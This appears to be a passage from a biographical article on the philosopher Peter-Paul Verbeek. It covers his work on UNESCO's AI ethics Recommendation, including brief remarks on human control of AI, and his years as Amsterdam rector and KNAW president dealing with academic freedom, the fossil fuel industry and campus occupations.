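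In the preamble, UNESCO warns that AI could "disrupt local and regional ethical standards and values". Verbeek regarded such change as normal and sometimes welcome, as with anaesthesia. For many governments, though, it probably was a danger, since they did not expect to build the technology themselves.

The September draft requires that it always be possible to hold a person or an existing legal entity responsible, at every stage of an AI system's life. Verbeek's critics would have chosen the same position. Verbeek, one of the drafters, could support it because his idea of shared agency did not mean that a machine should take the blame. That idea is not apparent in the Recommendation, however.

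### Is AI a tool, and could it take over?

On a panel in Geneva, several of Verbeek's fellow speakers described AI as a tool. Mei Lin Fung, a former software developer, compared it with fire, which can help people or burn the house down. Verbeek replied that people need to get beyond the idea that humans set the goals and AI merely carries them out. AI also affects how people pursue their goals, so designers have to consider its ethical significance while making it.

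Verbeek gave the example of a hiring algorithm at Amazon, which he said had learned from the profiles of people who had succeeded there and so selected similar people. He overstated the case by saying that Amazon hired only white middle-aged men as a result. The company had been experimenting with a tool that marked down women's applications, and it dropped the project. But the example supports his point about transparency. Someone could read every line of such a program without finding the bias, because it came from the data.

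Verbeek said that many organisations were drawing up principles for AI and that "they all look the same". He thought the usual lists dealt too much with individuals, their freedom and their data, and too little with communities. He wanted to add cultural and gender diversity, and a fuller idea of democracy in which people count as members of a community as well as voters. He also thought a good list was not enough, and that designers should work out in advance how a system will affect a practice such as teaching or health care, identify the values at stake, and consider them again when people introduce and use the system.

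Verbeek also gave autonomy an unusual meaning. His theory held that people could not free themselves from AI's influence. He wanted them instead to recognise how it affects their choices and to enter into an "engaged critical relation" with it, much as he had advised parents to do with the ultrasound scan. This helps to explain how he could put his name to "human control at all times" while rejecting the picture of sovereign humans using neutral tools. He seems to have understood control more as the ability to question and shape a system's influence than as direct command of the system.

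He dismissed the idea of machines escaping control, telling the audience that AI was not going to take over the world or replace humanity. He gave no reasons for this prediction, but said that people who frame the debate that way miss the right question, which is "how to deal with AI in a good way".

Verbeek's advice to concentrate on use gives no reason to leave out the risk of losing control of AI. Konstantinos Karachalios of the engineers' association IEEE raised that risk in the same session without talking about machines taking over. He asked what would happen if someone connected AI to a system for responding to nuclear attack and it made an error. He said that people had overruled their computers in such cases in the past, but might lose the nerve to do so. His question is about both how to deal with AI and losing control of it, and it has become more pressing now that AI systems act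 for long periods without anyone checking each step.

### A voluntary text

The most obvious criticism of the Recommendation is that no state has to follow it. Parliaments do not need to ratify UNESCO's recommendations. The organisation only invites its members to apply them and to report on what they have done, generally every four years. A government that ignores the Recommendation therefore risks only an embarrassing report, whereas companies can be fined for breaking the European Union's AI Act. At Russia's request, the delegates added that states apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis", though several of them thought this was already obvious.

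Member states therefore gave up little by agreeing to the text. Computer Weekly reported that all of them adopted it, including China and the United Kingdom, although it deals with surveillance and social scoring, the rating of citizens by their behaviour. The United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, was not a member at the time and attended the negotiations as an observer. It rejoined UNESCO in 2023, and in 2025 it announced that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

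But the text was also stronger because it was voluntary. When Russia and Iran wanted to make a paragraph on open data subject to national legislation, a large majority refused, arguing that a non-binding text left every country's laws intact anyway. Delegates used the same reasoning to avoid weakening the passage on business. A treaty would have given governments much more reason to fight over each clause, and fewer would probably have signed it.

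The Recommendation's effect depends on what governments do with it, and it provides for two instruments to help them apply it. In a readiness assessment, a country examines how well its laws, institutions, education and technology equip it to apply the principles. In an ethical impact assessment, an authority examines the likely effects of a particular AI system. Russia objected during the negotiations that evaluation was not UNESCO's business, and the delegates limited this help to "interested" states. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024), a survey by the UN's telecommunications agency, describes a network of experts who use both instruments to advise governments on request.

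Unlike most of the hundred or so lists of AI principles, the Recommendation has led to practical work. It is harder to show that this work has changed what governments do. A ministry can complete a readiness assessment without changing its laws, and a new AI law may owe more to the European Union's example or to domestic pressure. The best evidence would be a government that changed or abandoned an AI system because of an impact assessment. The Recommendation probably matters most in countries with few specialists and little AI law, where officials can adopt its definitions and methods instead of inventing their own.

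## Rector in Amsterdam and president of the Royal Academy: academic freedom and responsibility

In June 2022 the supervisory board of the University of Amsterdam named Verbeek rector magnificus for four years from 1 October, to succeed Karen Maex. The university said that both the student council and the works council had recommended him. Verbeek had helped to write principles for governments at UNESCO, and as rector he would have to apply principles himself. He said that students and young researchers wanted to lead the way to a more just and sustainable world, and that they were "entitled to expect their university to take the lead in this alongside them".

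He also held a chair in "Philosophy and Ethics of Science and Technology in a Changing World" at the Institute of Physics, an unusual place for a philosopher. Verbeek lists the chair on his website, where he also mentions *Wat maakt de mens?* ("What makes a human being?"), a book he wrote with two colleagues. Dutch secondary schools use the book for the final philosophy exam from 2024 to 2028.

### Academic freedom before the rectorship

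Verbeek had already spoken about academic freedom in Amsterdam in 2015, at the opening of the academic year. Earlier that year, students had occupied the Maagdenhuis, the university's administrative centre, in a revolt against management by efficiency targets. Protesters also blocked the entrance on the day of his speech, and the ceremony started late. In the speech, which ScienceGuide published as *Freedom does not come for free* (2015), he drew on the German philosopher Karl Jaspers and argued that academic freedom implies engagement with society.

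He then joined the KNAW's Committee for the Freedom of Scientific Pursuit, which had mainly written to foreign governments about persecuted researchers. In 2021 it addressed academic freedom in the Netherlands. KNAW's *Academische vrijheid in Nederland* (2021) ("Academic freedom in the Netherlands") defines academic freedom as the principle that staff of academic institutions can freely do research, make their findings public and teach. This includes choosing their topics, methods and academic partners. The freedom comes with the job, so a chemist who comments on migration has the same freedom of speech as any citizen but cannot appeal to academic freedom. The committee also wrote that university boards should interfere in research and teaching no more than is reasonable.

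Verbeek was a member of the committee when it wrote this under the lawyer Paul van der Heijden, and became its chair afterwards. In U-Today's *You always have to be open to better ideas*, an interview about the new post, he called the underfunding of research a serious danger to academic freedom because it leaves little time to develop a contrarian idea. He also thought universities used too many temporary contracts. The complaint that "you can't say anything anymore" seemed to him more like a rhetorical strategy, but he added that real self-censorship would be a threat.

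### The Academy Lecture

Verbeek set out his own view of academic freedom in "Academic freedom as a challenge", a lecture he gave at the KNAW on 30 May 2023, eight months into his rectorship (Verbeek, 2023, *Academy Lecture 2023*). He accepted the committee's definition but wanted to go further and ask what kind of freedom academic freedom is.

1. Science and society have become closely intertwined. Society needs research to deal with problems such as climate change, and those problems increasingly set the research agenda.
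2. Scientists therefore have two tasks that pull in different directions. They should supply independent knowledge that everyone can rely on, and they should help to make the world better. Verbeek calls this the "science paradox".
3. Each task has its own kind of freedom. Verbeek takes the distinction from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Negative freedom is the absence of interference, and positive freedom is the ability to pursue a goal.
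4. The two can conflict. A researcher who cares about public health may refuse to work with a tobacco company, and so uses her positive freedom to limit her own choice of partners.
5. Nobody can avoid the conflict by staying neutral, because research and teaching affect society in any case. Jean-Paul Sartre wrote that people are "condemned" to freedom, since even refusing to choose is a choice. Verbeek applies this to scientists.
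6. Academic freedom is therefore a task as well as a right. Scientists have to combine curiosity with social engagement, and others may hold them to account for how they do it.

On this view, academic responsibility means answering for the effects of one's research and teaching. According to the fifth step, a scientist who wants nothing to do with society has still made a choice, just as parents make a choice when they decline a routine ultrasound scan.

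He added the virtues of authenticity, which he took from Jaspers, and doubt, which he took from Søren Kierkegaard. Authenticity means thinking for oneself instead of following the crowd. Doubt had tormented Kierkegaard, but Verbeek wanted to cherish it. He welcomed demonstrations at universities because they make people doubt, but he said that "academic freedom is lost" once demonstrators make demands that they will not discuss.

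He proposed that every university have an ethics committee to examine research, teaching and outside partnerships and to advise the deans. He thought the whole university should draw up its standards through dialogue and review them from time to time.

The fourth step is hard to reconcile with this proposal. A researcher who turns down tobacco money limits only herself, while an ethics committee may also limit colleagues who disagree with it. Verbeek asked whether such restraint should apply to individuals or to whole institutions, but did not settle the question. He also said that only frameworks with almost universal support, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, can justify restricting academic freedom. Rules drawn up by one university's staff and students will rarely have that much support. The lecture therefore contains a strict test and a lenient one, and most of the disputes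 in Amsterdam concerned partnerships that might pass only the lenient one.

### Shell and the fossil fuel industry

In Verbeek's first year, climate activists occupied buildings at many Dutch universities and demanded that the universities break with the fossil fuel industry, above all with Shell. They argued that even joint research on sustainable energy was greenwashing, because it let Shell look green while the company delayed the energy transition. Researchers who worked with Shell replied that the transition needed its money and knowledge.

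The University of Amsterdam announced a temporary stop on new partnerships with the fossil fuel industry and held a university-wide dialogue. It then decided to keep working with fossil fuel companies only under strict conditions, according to a headline in the university newspaper Folia. The decision resembles guidance ethics, since the university mostly settled how to work with such companies.

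Verbeek said in his lecture that both sides wanted sustainable energy and disagreed only about whether Shell could help achieve it. If he was right, the dispute was largely about how much the company invests in the transition and whether it uses university projects to delay closing oil and gas fields. These are factual questions, which a dialogue about values cannot answer. Setting conditions for collaboration can do more to answer them, provided someone checks after a few years whether the projects sped up the transition. But such conditions still restrict researchers whose projects don't meet them, and the KNAW's definition of academic freedom includes a researcher's choice of partner.

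### The Laurens Buijs case

The other controversy of that year began when Laurens Buijs, a social sciences lecturer, complained that "woke" ideas were threatening academic freedom at the university. An independent committee under Carel Stolker, a former rector of Leiden, investigated his complaint. Verbeek mentioned the inquiry in his lecture without naming Buijs and said only that he looked forward to the report. He was wise to say no more, given his earlier remark about rhetorical strategies.

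He used the word "woke" reluctantly. To some people, he said, it means a movement that helps disadvantaged groups feel safe, and to others a culture in which they must watch their words. He pointed out that both camps can appeal to the freedom to question assumptions. A gender scholar questions what most people take for granted, and a colleague may want to question that scholar's conclusions.

Stolker's committee likewise gave diversity and inclusion the same standing as academic freedom, describing both ideals as powerful and vulnerable. Machiel Keestra, the university's diversity officer, objected in *Developments within science also hinder academic freedom* (2023) that the committee's report did not consider what the attacks on scientists' expertise mean for their freedom.

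In his lecture, Verbeek asks everyone to have the courage to doubt and to leave room for uncomfortable ideas, but he does not say what a dean should do when students find a lecturer's statements hurtful. The 2021 report is more useful here. It protects what scientists say in connection with their work, including provisional views, and requires teachers to give students a safe setting where people argue with reasons. A dean can at least ask whether a disputed statement belonged to the lecturer's field and whether students were free to contradict it.

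### The occupations of spring 2024

The war in Gaza led to the hardest conflict of Verbeek's term. In May 2024 protesters camped on university grounds and occupied buildings, demanding that the university cut its ties with Israeli universities. The police removed them. Verbeek later said that the images reminded him of a war zone and that many people at the university had found the period traumatic.

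Verbeek negotiated with the occupiers and told the television programme *Nieuwsuur* that they had worn masks, so he did not know exactly who they were. Many viewers remembered this. Some called him weak and his university "woke". In Hemmer's *Farewell rector Peter-Paul Verbeek*, an interview in Folia from August 2026, he replied that he had wanted to keep talking to his own students, and that they had a reason for organising an occupation. He added that the university had not simply let them stay, since the evacuation followed shortly after the talks.

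The masks are a problem for his theory. If academic freedom means answering for how one uses it, someone who negotiates anonymously is not meeting that responsibility. The protesters could reply that a student who shows her face risks disciplinary measures or online harassment, and that the university was far more powerful than they were. Verbeek's decision to talk to them anyway fits his view that protest deserves a hearing. The evacuations are harder to judge. By the standard of his lecture, whether they fit that view depends on whether the occupiers were still willing to discuss their demands, and the two sides were unlikely to agree about that.

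The consultancy Berenschot criticised the university's leaders from the opposite direction, concluding that they had shown too little empathy towards their own students and staff. Verbeek noted that the newspaper NRC had reported this conclusion in the same article as the criticism of his talks with masked protesters, and said that the two "cannot both be true".

The critics who called Verbeek weak were judging the talks with the occupiers, while Berenschot objected to how the leadership treated its own community. These criticisms can both be right, because a board may spend an evening negotiating with a small group of occupiers and still neglect the thousands of students and employees who saw riot police on their campus. When Hemmer asked whether he would have done anything differently, Verbeek answered that he wouldn't know, which was disappointing from a rector who had made doubt a part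 of academic freedom.

### "Ethical, not political"

Verbeek thought the university had gained something from the conflict. It drew up an ethical framework for collaboration with outside parties and wrote new house rules with its representative bodies. He said these rules protect the right to demonstrate much more clearly. The framework carries out the main proposal of his lecture, made a year before the occupations. More generally, he concluded that the university should treat such matters as "an ethical issue, not a political choice". In his view, it should use its freedom in an ethically responsible way and not take political positions.

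Critics on the right can object that a university that breaks with Israeli institutions during a war has taken a side, whatever it calls its reasons. The KNAW met this objection in September 2025, before Verbeek's presidency, when its board published a statement on Gaza. Joost Eerdmans, who leads the right-wing party JA21, put written questions about the statement to Gouke Moes, the education minister (Eerdmans and Moes, 2025, *Vragen van het lid Eerdmans (JA21)*). Eerdmans described it as a call to boycott Israeli scientists in European research programmes. He also asked how the minister would guard academic freedom when the KNAW, as its guardian, took such a one-sided political position, according to the questions published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament.

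Pro-Palestinian protesters can use Verbeek's own fifth step to attack the same distinction from the other side. If refusing to choose is also a choice, a university that keeps its Israeli partners is not neutral either. It helps maintain their standing and should answer for that. On this view, calling the decision "ethical" lets the board avoid saying plainly where it stands.

Both objections show that the university's decisions have political effects, which Verbeek's theory already implies. His distinction can still hold if it concerns the grounds for a decision. A board decides politically when it wants to support one party to a conflict, and ethically when it asks what a particular partnership contributes to and applies the same standard to every partner.

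The framework would be hard to call non-political if it led the university to drop an Israeli partner for its links with an army but keep a Chinese or American partner with similar links. André Nollkaemper, an Amsterdam professor of international law, offered a usable standard in an interview for Advalvas' *Haatcampagnes, politieke druk en minder vrije wetenschap* (2026) ("Hate campaigns, political pressure and less free science"). He said that a project may have nothing to do with oppression, but the closer it comes to it, the more reason there is to refuse. He left that judgement to the academic community. Because his standard concerns projects, it gives less support to a ban on all the universities of one country, whose researchers include critics of their government.

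Verbeek's 2022 promise is in tension with all this. A rector who tells students that their university should lead the way to a more just world should expect them to name an injustice and ask him to act.

### Teaching, artificial intelligence and the acting presidency

The university took up some of the lecture's ideas in its new vision on education, which puts more emphasis on "academic citizenship". Verbeek explained this as the ability to listen, stay open to other views and play a responsible part in society. The university linked it to three core values: curiosity, engagement and independent-mindedness.

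When he left, Jolande Sap, who chaired the supervisory board, credited him with contributions to the educational vision, the ethical framework and "the responsible use of AI and digital technology". She did not name a particular measure on AI, so it is difficult to judge how much he changed in that area. He discussed AI in a podcast by SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes. The announcement on his website lists discrimination among the risks, along with a possible loss of control as AI becomes smarter, a worry he had dismissed in Geneva in 2019.

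The university's leadership changed several times during his term. When he announced his departure, he had also been acting president for six months, leading the whole executive board as well as its academic side.

### President of the KNAW

The KNAW elected Verbeek president in January 2026. He told the University of Amsterdam that deciding to leave had been very difficult but that he had long wanted the post. He described the academy as "the voice and conscience of science" and wanted to help it connect science and society. He stepped down as rector on 31 August, a month before the end of his four-year term, and took office at the KNAW the next day.

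Six weeks later, on 14 October, the KNAW advised the government to put academic freedom in the constitution. The advice came out under Verbeek's presidency, but he was not on the committee that prepared it. In the spring of 2025 the KNAW had asked whether Dutch academic freedom was well enough protected against the kind of attack then under way in the United States. On 30 May 2025 the then education minister wrote to the Tweede Kamer that he would request advice on the matter. Universiteit Leiden's *Vasiliki Kosta appointed member of the Committee of the KNAW* (2026) shows that the committee, which had seven members and was led by Nollkaemper, was at work by March 2026 and planned to publish that summer.

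According to Cursor's *KNAW calls for legal protection of academic freedom* (2026), the committee found that Dutch legislation only requires universities to "respect" academic freedom, without defining it, and that the constitution protects freedom of expression but does not mention academic freedom. Nieuws.nl's *KNAW* (2026) lists the proposed remedies. Parliament should specify in the higher education act who must protect academic freedom, who enjoys it and when others may restrict it. Including academic freedom in the constitution would make it depend less on changing majorities. A national code of conduct would leave institutions to work out the details.

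This mostly protects negative freedom, which Verbeek had called necessary but insufficient. It could also cause trouble for policies like the ones he introduced in Amsterdam. Nollkaemper sees a risk that more people will appeal to their academic freedom. He does not predict lawsuits, but thinks a researcher might sue if her university board forbids her to work with the fossil fuel industry. A judge would have to decide whether a framework that emerged from a dialogue within one university justifies restricting her. The strict test in Verbeek's lecture suggests that it does not.

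A second KNAW report, on freedom of expression, came out the same day. Its lead author was Ineke Sluiter, a former president of the academy. It calls for minimal government interference, and its advice to universities bears directly on Verbeek's years as rector. According to van den Beukel in *KNAW-advies*, the report recommends that universities be reluctant to break off partnerships. They may suspend one that conflicts with their core values, but must then be explicit, consistent and transparent about it. The article gives Amsterdam's ties with the fossil fuel industry and Israeli universities as examples of such conflicts.

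The report also recommends that boards allow teach-ins, demonstrations and talks by controversial speakers where they responsibly can. Amsterdam had not always managed this; an interview with a politician from Vlaams Belang, a Flemish far-right party, fell through because of its expected impact on the campus. The academy holds that scientists may wear a lab coat or gown at a demonstration only if they can justify the protest from their own expertise, because otherwise they claim the authority of science without having earned it.

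Rianne Letschert, the education minister, promised a full response before the Christmas holidays. People disagree about how bad the situation is. The Netherlands scores 0.76 out of 1 on the international Academic Freedom Index, lower than most countries in the European Union. But the Rathenau Institute examined such rankings at Letschert's request and found their results mixed and sometimes contradictory, according to Advalvas' *Meten is weten* ("Measuring is knowing") of 3 December. The institute wants a national instrument that measures the freedom to study, teach, do research and publish the results.
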